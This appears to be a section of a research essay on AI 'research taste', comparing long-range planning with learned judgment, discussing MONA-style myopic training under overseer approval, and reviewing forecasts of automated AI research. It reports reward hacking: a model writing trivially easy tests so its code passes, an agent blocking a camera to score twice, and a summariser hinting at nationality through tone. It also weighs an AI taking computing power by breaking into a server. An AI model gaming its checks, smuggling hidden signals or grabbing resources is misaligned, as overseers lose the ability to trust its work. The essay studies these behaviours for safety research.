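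Barak and Edelman similarly distinguish short-term from long-term work in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They count a scientific paper as a short-term product, along with software and bridge designs, because other people can evaluate it on its own merits. They count the strategy of a company or a country as long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence before trying it. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with only short-term goals.

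But by this test, the choice of a research direction is long-term. Reviewers can judge a finished paper, but they can't confidently judge whether a laboratory should spend five years on resistant tumours until someone has done that work. Even for much smaller projects, Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for untried ideas poorly predicted how the ideas turned out. The replies from Carlsmith and from Barak and Edelman therefore apply better to the work within a project than to the choice of project.

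Barak and Edelman argue that extra skill has diminishing returns for long-term choices. Many real systems are chaotic, so beyond some point in the future even an excellent forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. They cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2, even though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about research, since firms also look for many qualities in a chief executive that such tests don't measure. The forecasting argument is stronger, because if nobody can predict what a field will look like in ten years, an AI that plans ten years of research in detail gains little over one that picks a promising area and responds to results.

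The first premise also depends on people being able to describe the outcome in advance, which they often can't do in open-ended research. Krebs couldn't have set out to discover ornithine's role in making urea, because he didn't suspect it until an experiment surprised him. The premise fits missions like curing cancer much better than investigations like the biologist's, where taste includes working out what would be worth finding.

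The other premises depend on what "new" means. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network could handle positions it had never seen because it had learned to score positions rather than memorizing replies. Barnett and Gillen's argument about the effort of preparing for every obstacle is therefore much stronger against memorized plans than against a learned score. But the rules of chess never change, while a research project can meet an obstacle that makes the old cues misleading. Nobody knows how often large projects meet such obstacles, or how large a project must be before learned habits stop working.

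Unfamiliar obstacles are also hard for planners, whose predictions about them come from the same past experience. A planner's advantage is that she can combine familiar facts in a new way. Someone who wants to measure the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and then learns that squid have unusually thick nerve fibers, can reason that an electrode would fit inside one. That takes a goal and one step of look-ahead. She could make the connection without planning any later experiments, as could the scientists Hamming described, who kept a list of problems ready for a new idea.

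The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in a way that partly supports Barnett and Gillen. They began with reasonable hypotheses, met problems and couldn't recover. But they did pursue an outcome persistently, since each kept working toward a paper it could defend. They needed better judgment about whether that paper was worth writing. So the premises are good reasons to think that a research system must keep an aim in view and adapt when its methods fail. They don't establish that it must compare long sequences of steps, because it could adapt by repeatedly choosing a good next step.

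### Planning research without wanting the result

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated this question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo was more hopeful that AI systems could do valuable science before they became dangerously goal-directed. Yudkowsky argued that solving very hard problems largely consists of searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. In his view, developers who train a system until it can solve such problems will therefore get a powerful search of this kind, even if they only wanted scientific answers.

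On this view, a system that only recommends research and leaves the decisions to people can still be dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay on the same problem, attributes the danger to the search itself, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the deadly ones. Suppose a health ministry asks for the research programme most likely to eliminate a disease within five years. Even if the system doesn't want anything, the highest-scoring programme might depend on releasing an engineered virus, and the ministry might miss the risk among hundreds of technical steps.

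This worry is much greater for a five-year programme than for the biologist's next experiment. A system that only ranks three experiments by how much she would learn from them has little opportunity to propose something catastrophic. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to ask such systems narrow questions, if a series of them is enough to direct a large project.

A commenter on Barnett and Gillen's report suggested that developers could select a system's outputs for scientific value regardless of their effects. For example, a system could write a thousand explanations of why the cultures survived and keep the one that best fits the data, without considering what anyone will do after reading it. But Barnett and Gillen's premises suggest that nobody can judge a research direction while ignoring everything that follows from it, because a strategy for a hard task is good only if it leads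 to the outcome.

Project C is a tool worth building only for the work it supports, so a system that ignored all effects would give it no value. To see C's value, a system only has to consider C's effect on project A, which is a tiny part of all its effects on the world. The system doesn't have to consider whether building C would also bring the laboratory more money, or the system itself more computers. Choosing good directions therefore requires some foresight about research, but it doesn't require wanting the world to turn out a certain way.

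*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two AI safety researchers, is about whether a system's planning would stay within such limits. They discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project by the methods a person would use. They agree that it would have to set objectives, divide them into parts, plan, test its ideas and revise its plans. One of them, Matt, thinks it could do all this and still see no reason to break into a server for more computing power, even if it knew how. In his view, it would be good at carrying out research projects without trying to bring about a result by every available route.

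The other speaker doubts that the planning would stay inside the project. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, look for possible sources, and try several ways of getting it. A system trained on thousands of such cases would learn the general habit, which would also apply to a shortage of computing power. He thinks a truly novel six-month project would contain more than ten parts that differ more from the system's training than obtaining computing power does. Matt said he could not refute this. But the claim requires a way to measure how different two tasks are for a neural network, and both speakers accept that they don't have one.

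They also disagree about how systems become more capable. Matt thinks systems mostly improve by storing the results of more and more useful computation, which is how the chess network learned from Stockfish. The other speaker thinks that stored results help least, and planning matters most, when an obstacle is new.

How stable an AI's taste would be depends on which speaker is right. Matt imagines training a model to favour one scientist's style of research. He expects this to change which ideas the model considers but not its goal, so it might never think of some effective directions. The other speaker expects a capable agent to notice after six months that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and to correct this by studying how other researchers get theirs. If he is right, developers can't rely on a trained taste for modest, safe projects, because the agent would treat the taste as an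 obstacle. Neither speaker offers an experiment that would settle the question.

### Agents that follow an overseer's judgment

If choosing a research direction requires foresight, an overseer can supply it instead of the AI. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate highest if she thought about it at length, and do not themselves optimize for later outcomes. If the overseer would rate the surviving cultures at 16, the rig at 12 and the extension at 10, the agent picks the cultures because their rating is highest. Even if the odd result turns out to be contamination, the agent has met its objective, which was to take the highest-rated action.

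Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts a model to collect the most reward over the whole series of steps. It therefore encourages an early action that earns nothing if that action makes a large reward possible later. Under MONA, training for each step counts only that step's reward:

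π(s) = argmax over a of [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ]

Here π(s) is the action the model learns to take in situation s, and "argmax" means the action a with the highest total. The immediate reward is r_I. The approval r_A, which supplies all the foresight in the formula, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps.

Whether the agent builds the tool in Project C depends on the overseer. Doing A now has an expected immediate reward of 40, while C has an immediate reward of −10. If the overseer gives neither any approval, the agent does A. If she sees that C raises A's chance of success to 90%, she approves C by 80, the value of being able to do A with those better odds. C's total is then −10 + 80 = 70, so the agent builds the tool. Even if she underestimates the benefit, the agent still makes the right choice as long as she approves C by more than 50.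 If she is slow to notice that a rival has already published A, the agent will build a tool that nobody needs.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are the best possible if the overseer is perfect, meaning that r_A equals the expected value of the next situation under the best possible later choices. Their formula is then the Bellman equation, with the overseer supplying V. They also prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approvals reflect how well that expert would do from each situation onward. The agent can do better than the expert because it compares all the available options at every step, including directions that she would never have proposed but can recognize as better than her own.

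So MONA still requires long-range judgment, but from the overseer rather than the agent. She may plan, working through what each direction would lead to, or she may make a one-step judgment, having supervised so many projects that she can rate a new one at a glance. The agent learns from her rating in the same way in both cases.

Scientific Thinker's training already has roughly this form, since its judge rates each idea immediately, without waiting to see how it turns out. All the foresight comes from the judge, so Scientific Thinker also learns the judge's flaws, such as any tendency to rate ideas as if they will work.

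MONA doesn't prevent the agent from planning either. A model could spend an hour comparing sequences of experiments before it proposes one, if that helps it find a proposal the overseer will rate highly. The method only removes the reward for choices that pay off in later steps for reasons the overseer hasn't seen, which is meant to keep the agent from pursuing distant outcomes.

### What MONA prevents

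Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, each of which may look harmless. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so its scores rose while its programs did badly on proper tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. An AI scientist could hack its reward in a similar way by starting with a study that defines success so that its later results are bound to meet it.

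Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world, is an example with clearer numbers. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box. But if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can deliver two, which earns it another point and loses it only 0.01 for each of the few extra steps.

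Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final results for neural networks from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Under MONA, the agent got no immediate reward for blocking the camera and no credit for it from the approval. The approval was calculated from how useful each move would be to an agent that delivers one box honestly. No overseer of research has ratings that reliable. Heath replaced the calculated approval with ratings from a trained model, and in the best run the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects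 too little training and is weak evidence of how well learned ratings could work.

The ratings also must not depend on how the agent's actions turn out. In another experiment, a language model summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected the applicants from the summaries alone. The data was set up so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while finances matched it 70% of the time. When summaries were rated by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It did this even though MONA limited its training to a single step.

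This is awkward for research taste, because judgment is best learned from results. An agent trained with MONA can still use results to choose its next step. If a pilot study fails, the overseer also knows and can rate later proposals accordingly. But she can't go back and reward the decision to run a pilot after it leads to a discovery. The agent's taste therefore improves mainly as the overseer's does. She could learn from how other people's projects turned out, as Scientific Judge did. But if she also learned from the agent's own successes, the agent would again get some reward for results that only look good.

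### Directions the overseer can't recognize

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could do anything important. His *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* examines an earlier proposal that he now regards as the same idea as MONA. In it, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. An overseer checks some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the latest proposal. Byrnes accepts that this would stop training from gradually rewarding small, unnoticed attempts to gain power, but he thinks the AI would lose too much ability.

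The overseer lacks the context that the AI has built up during the project. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This could be the right question, but the overseer would have to understand much of the design to know that. Because the AI is trying only to get a high rating, she must also distinguish this proposal from perhaps a million similar ones that would achieve nothing. A supervisor of the biologist's laboratory would have the same difficulty if, four months in, the AI proposed growing the surviving cells at a lower temperature.

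A related objection is that the value of information depends on what the chooser doesn't yet know. Byrnes imagines an AI that asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, and the AI will say whatever earns the best rating. Similarly, suppose the AI is almost certain from its earlier experiments that a method will fail, while the overseer thinks the chances are even. She will rate a test of the method highly, so the AI will follow her uncertainty instead of its own and run an experiment from which it learns almost nothing.

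This objection bears directly on research taste, because much of taste is choosing informative experiments. Farquhar and colleagues let the AI explain its proposal before the overseer rates it, which could give her some of the missing context. They warn that the AI could also win a high rating with a persuasive but misleading explanation.

Byrnes also expects the AI to avoid any step whose point people can't see, and Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players until later in the match. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never have played it. Such an AI would also miss some research directions that look pointless but turn out brilliantly.

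How much would be lost depends on how often that happens and on whether anyone could have told the brilliant directions from the pointless ones. In Go, the program had an exact score at the end of each game. A research agent that learned strange strategies from imperfect measures of success might find a great idea, or it might find another way to fool the measure, as the agent that blocked the camera did. Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs many attempts to discover such a strategy, and a laboratory chooses a five-year direction only a few times, so MONA may give up less for those choices than it does in Go.

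Byrnes's last objection is that the AI might come to want distant outcomes anyway. To predict how the overseer will rate a proposal, it has to predict what she expects to happen, and its own expectations about the future will help. If it develops desires about the future that usually lead to well-rated proposals, training on the next step will strengthen them. These desires could become dangerous later if they no longer match what the overseer wants. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as the human brain does, and says his conclusions may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues don't rule the problem out, since they claim only that MONA removes an incentive.

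Developers can adjust how much long-range planning they leave to the AI by changing the size of each step. If each step is one experiment, the overseer does nearly all the long-range planning. If each step is a six-month project, the AI can plan freely within it, and the overseer judges only whether the project was a good proposal. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For research, this probably means small steps in new areas and larger ones in familiar areas.

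Small steps take up a lot of the overseer's time. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI can't do research much faster than people do if it has to wait for them to understand its work, including the directions that lead nowhere. They have in mind an AI that speeds up research thirtyfold, so a project that takes people three years would take about five weeks, including every pause for approval. If the pauses add up to a tenth of the original three years, the project can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly the AI does the rest.

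A trained model could rate proposals in seconds, but it would need good taste itself. Even the best model that Baig and colleagues tested on AI safety proposals did little better than guessing.

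## What forecasts of automated AI research assume about taste

Anyone forecasting when AI will automate AI research has to decide how quickly models' taste will improve and how much that improvement matters. Some forecasters treat taste as a separate skill that improves at its own rate. Others expect it to improve as models become able to carry out longer tasks, and some leave it out. These choices fit different answers to whether taste is long-range planning or a learned one-step judgment, although the forecasters don't describe them that way.

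### Taste as a multiplier on experiments

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives taste a central role. Its members wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and goes on to surpass people at every kind of mental work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a newer simulation, which divides AI research into two skills. Coding covers building and running experiments. Research taste covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, much like the wide definition that Jaffe and Sherburn use. The simulation combines them as

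research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on its coding labour and computing power. A laboratory with a taste of 2 gets as much from 50 experiments as one with a taste of 1 gets from 100.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that faster coding eventually stops helping because experiments still need computing power. He recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up software research only about 15 times. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so he expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste.

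The simulation first predicts when an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It does this by extrapolating models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest coding tasks the models can complete reliably. Separate parameters set how good the AI's taste is when it takes over the coding and how fast that taste improves. The next milestone comes when the AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

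Time horizons and taste are partly linked in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, says the group currently picks a time horizon and guesses what level of skill at choosing experiments goes with it. He would rather link taste to how much AI speeds up coding. With his settings, the AI has the taste of a median AI company researcher in May 2030, when it makes coding about ten times faster. The model also assumes that if coding skill improves quickly, taste probably will too.

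### Where the numbers come from

The model needs an estimate of how much good taste speeds up research. For AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first, or 3.25 times faster counting only the choice of experiments. AI 2027 bases its roughly threefold gap between median and best taste on the second figure.

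Eight friends' impressions are a weak basis for such an important number. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about proposals, so a reputation for good taste may partly reflect luck or popular opinions. The eight may be better judges than this suggests, because people at AI companies often see within weeks whether a colleague's experiment was worth running.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then defined a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is two more jumps of the same size above the best human, which makes its taste worth about 3.25² ≈ 10 times as much as the best human's. They guess that the ceiling on taste is at least 1,000 times human level, mainly because they see no sign that taste levels off among the best people. That is a reason to expect some room above the best people, but it is little help in estimating how much.

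In the newer model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much taste as a median researcher. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Since the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, that factor is about 1.5.

The model also needs an estimate of how fast AI moves up this scale. It ties taste to effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a tenfold increase in effective compute lifts an AI by one standard deviation, its taste is multiplied by about 1.5, and a lift of two standard deviations multiplies it by about 2.3. The AI Futures Project estimated this speed from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

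Progress on those measures may be a poor guide to progress in taste. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network improved by learning from billions of reliable scores, and nobody has a similar set of scores for research directions. Jaffe and Sherburn have since measured a trend in taste directly, but their test doesn't cover choosing a problem, which is probably the part of taste with the slowest feedback.

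### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better taste leads to better software, which makes the AI more capable and so improves its taste again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Write S for the efficiency of the software, T for taste and X for throughput. The model's equation for progress is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β were zero, the same research effort would always produce the same percentage growth. The model's median case appears to use a β of 0.315, since that value reproduces the AI Futures Project's published result. At that value, each tenfold gain in efficiency roughly halves the growth from a given effort, because 10^(−0.315) is about 0.48. Lifland says he and his colleagues estimate β by running the simulation from the 2010s and fitting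 it to what happened.

Taste grows as effective compute to the power m. If the laboratory buys no new hardware, effective compute rises only through S, so T is proportional to S^m. If throughput is also fixed, dividing the equation by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(m−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find (m > β). Otherwise, progress slows down. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity".

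In the median case, m is 0.248, which is less than 0.315. A tenfold gain in efficiency then improves taste by 77%, but growth still slows by 14%. Software has to become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next three would take about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 years.

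AI 2027's older model was more aggressive, with each doubling of research speed taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the next three would take about 8, 6 and 4 months, and the equation would give an infinite research speed after a little over three years. In reality, limits on taste would have to stop this acceleration before then.

With Lifland's parameter estimates, 38% of the newer model's simulations accelerate through taste alone, and 17% accelerate at least as fast as AI 2027's model did. These percentages reflect the spread of his estimates, so they depend on his judgment as well as on data. An m of 0.248 means an AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations of taste for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A gain of about 1.7 would be enough for acceleration. Either figure could be right, because nobody knows precisely how fast taste improves.

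The 38% covers only taste, so it isn't the chance of fast progress overall. The full model adds new hardware and better coding, which can speed up research even when taste alone can't. Lifland gives a 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, slightly above the model's 26%.

None of this depends on whether taste is planning or one-step judgment. An AI could choose better experiments by comparing more sequences of steps or by scoring the options more accurately, and either would raise T in the model. But the model also assumes that taste depends only on effective compute, which may fit planning better than learned judgment. An AI that plans might improve just by reasoning better, while one that learns judgment from results also needs new results, which arrive no faster than before if throughput is fixed.

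Wang and colleagues' work suggests this could matter a lot, since past results improved Claude Opus 5's predictions far more than extra reasoning did. If taste in general also depends more on past results than on extra reasoning, it may improve more slowly than the model assumes when experiments are scarce, and faster when they are plentiful. Old lessons also go out of date as research advances, and would do so sooner if research sped up.

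### Taste as a part of longer tasks

Other forecasters see less of a boundary between taste and coding. METR, whose time-horizon tests the AI Futures Project uses, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In this research note, Thomas Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and leaves out more advanced taste.

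This view is plausible for choices within a project. Someone building a large program has to decide which part to try first, whether a failed test means the design is wrong, and when to start again. A researcher makes similar decisions about experiments. Lifland says AI needs much the same abilities for long tasks: correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, judging progress and switching to another approach. By that description, a test of time horizon already measures part of taste.

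Kwa's model, which has 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, assumes that AI takes over a growing share f of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest. When f is 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but extra labour has sharply diminishing returns. If the exponent on labour is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, research output rises by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Growth in computing power adds much more.

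The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa gets these results without assuming superhuman taste, and the AI in his model never automates everything. People could still be making the hardest choices of direction in 2035, even though research would already be much faster. He warns that if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, progress after that point could be faster than his model predicts.

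AI researchers interviewed by the research institute Epoch AI in 2024 about automating their work also named open-ended planning as one of the difficulties. If they meant that models couldn't keep track of a long sequence of steps, this supports the idea that models will gain taste as they learn to handle longer tasks. But they may have meant that models pick poor problems, which could equally be a failure of judgment. The models of 2024 were also much weaker at long tasks than today's.

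An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives a more recent reason for doubt. Their agents did all the engineering but were bad at deciding when to drop a hypothesis or an approach. So a model can complete long stretches of technical work without being good at the choices that Lifland and Kwa group with that work. Those choices may need a still longer time horizon, or feedback that coding tasks don't provide.

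### Progress without better taste

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers two readings of what weak taste in AI models would mean. The first is that progress compounds even without good taste. The second is that taste is a skill models will acquire, and their gains on Anthropic's own next-step test are consistent with this.

The AI Futures equation shows what the first reading requires. If taste never improves, m is zero, and each tenfold gain in software efficiency roughly halves the growth from a given amount of experimenting. To keep growing at the same rate, the laboratory has to roughly double its experimental throughput with each tenfold gain. It can't rely on faster coding forever, but it could buy more hardware or look for problems whose experiments need as little compute as those of the weak-to-strong agents.

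Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also has no separate number for taste. It models software progress as the product of two inputs, cognitive labor and computing power for experiments. AI does the cognitive labor, so the amount of labor grows as the software improves. The AI Futures Project objects that this measures improvements in AI as increases in the number of workers, which it considers a much less natural unit than the quality of their taste.

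Whether more workers can replace better taste depends partly on how taste works. Extra workers can compare more plans, but, as in the earlier calculation, this helps much less when their predictions are poor. A forecast that counts only thinking work is therefore more convincing for research where planning works well.

The economist Tom Cunningham argues that AI agents find shallow improvements and that these don't add up to deep ones, which means that gains may not keep compounding. For example, tuning might make a training method at most three times as efficient, however many experiments the agents run. Going further would take a different method that at first works worse than the tuned one, so agents that keep whatever scores highest would reject it.

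The AI Futures equation doesn't make this distinction, because it adds every gain to the same variable, S. If Cunningham is right, agents could make rapid gains for a while and then run out of things to tune. The weak-to-strong method brought no clear gain on a production model, but this is only weak evidence for his argument, since the researchers may have adapted the method poorly. But many small gains in AI research do last, and enough of them can make an ambitious experiment feasible.

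A deep improvement doesn't necessarily need a long plan. An agent could accept an early loss because it has worked out how the new method will improve, or because it has learned from similar cases that such methods often do. Nguyen and colleagues' small network learned to give up early successes, though it had a planner to learn from. An agent trained only on immediate gains is unlikely to learn to accept early losses.

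### Whether coding or taste comes first

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding before it mastered choosing experiments. They argued that coding data is easier to collect, and that it is easier to check whether a program works than whether someone chose the right experiment. Their argument is about feedback, and it would hold even if choosing experiments took no planning.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were unsure how much taste the first superhuman coder would have. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* puts its taste at the 25th percentile of researchers at leading AI companies. In the project's *Timelines Forecast*, two of the forecasters, including Lifland, expect at least the 50th percentile. To estimate how long it would take to close the remaining gap with the best human researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what such a coder might still lack. The table gives the time people would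 need to supply it without help from AI.

| What the coder still lacks | Chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| Training in research skills, at no greater computing cost | 25% | 2 years |
| Training in research skills, at a greater computing cost | 30% | About 5 years |
| A new training method | 30% | About 5 years |

With AI doing most of the work, they expected the whole step to take about four months.

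If taste is mostly long-range planning, AI should master coding and taste at nearly the same time. A system that can replace a whole coding staff must already manage long projects, so it would have most of the skills that research needs. One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's explanations for the first row is that a great engineer and a great scientist plan equally well and differ only in what they know. The third row also fits the planning view, because their example is training teams of agents on large projects that span years of simulated work. In both cases, taste should improve as time horizons grow.

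If taste is mostly learned judgment, time horizons are a poor guide to when models will acquire it. Models could become good at research choices with quick, plentiful results before they can do all the coding, yet remain bad long afterwards at choices whose results take years or are disputed. The fourth row fits this possibility, since one reason a new method might be needed is that contributions to science are hard to score. Some of the training tasks that Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest would teach judgment directly, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or using only older information to pick out the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months.

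On the mixed view, AI would learn to choose experiments early but would still need new results to correct its choices. Its taste would then improve fastest in fields where experiments are cheap, and a longer time horizon would help mainly where the AI can predict the results of later steps.

In 2025, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past comparisons of methods, which greatly improved its predictions of which method would work better. The training gave the model no practice at long tasks, so this part of taste improved through judgment alone. It also improved before full coding automation, since no model at the time could replace a company's coding staff.

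This is only a narrow part of taste, though, because the model compared two methods that people had already thought of, for problems already chosen. A similar experiment on research directions would need thousands of past choices with known results, including directions that people considered and rejected. AI companies could start recording such choices now, but many of the results would arrive only after 2032, when 99% of AI research is already automated in Kwa's median simulation.
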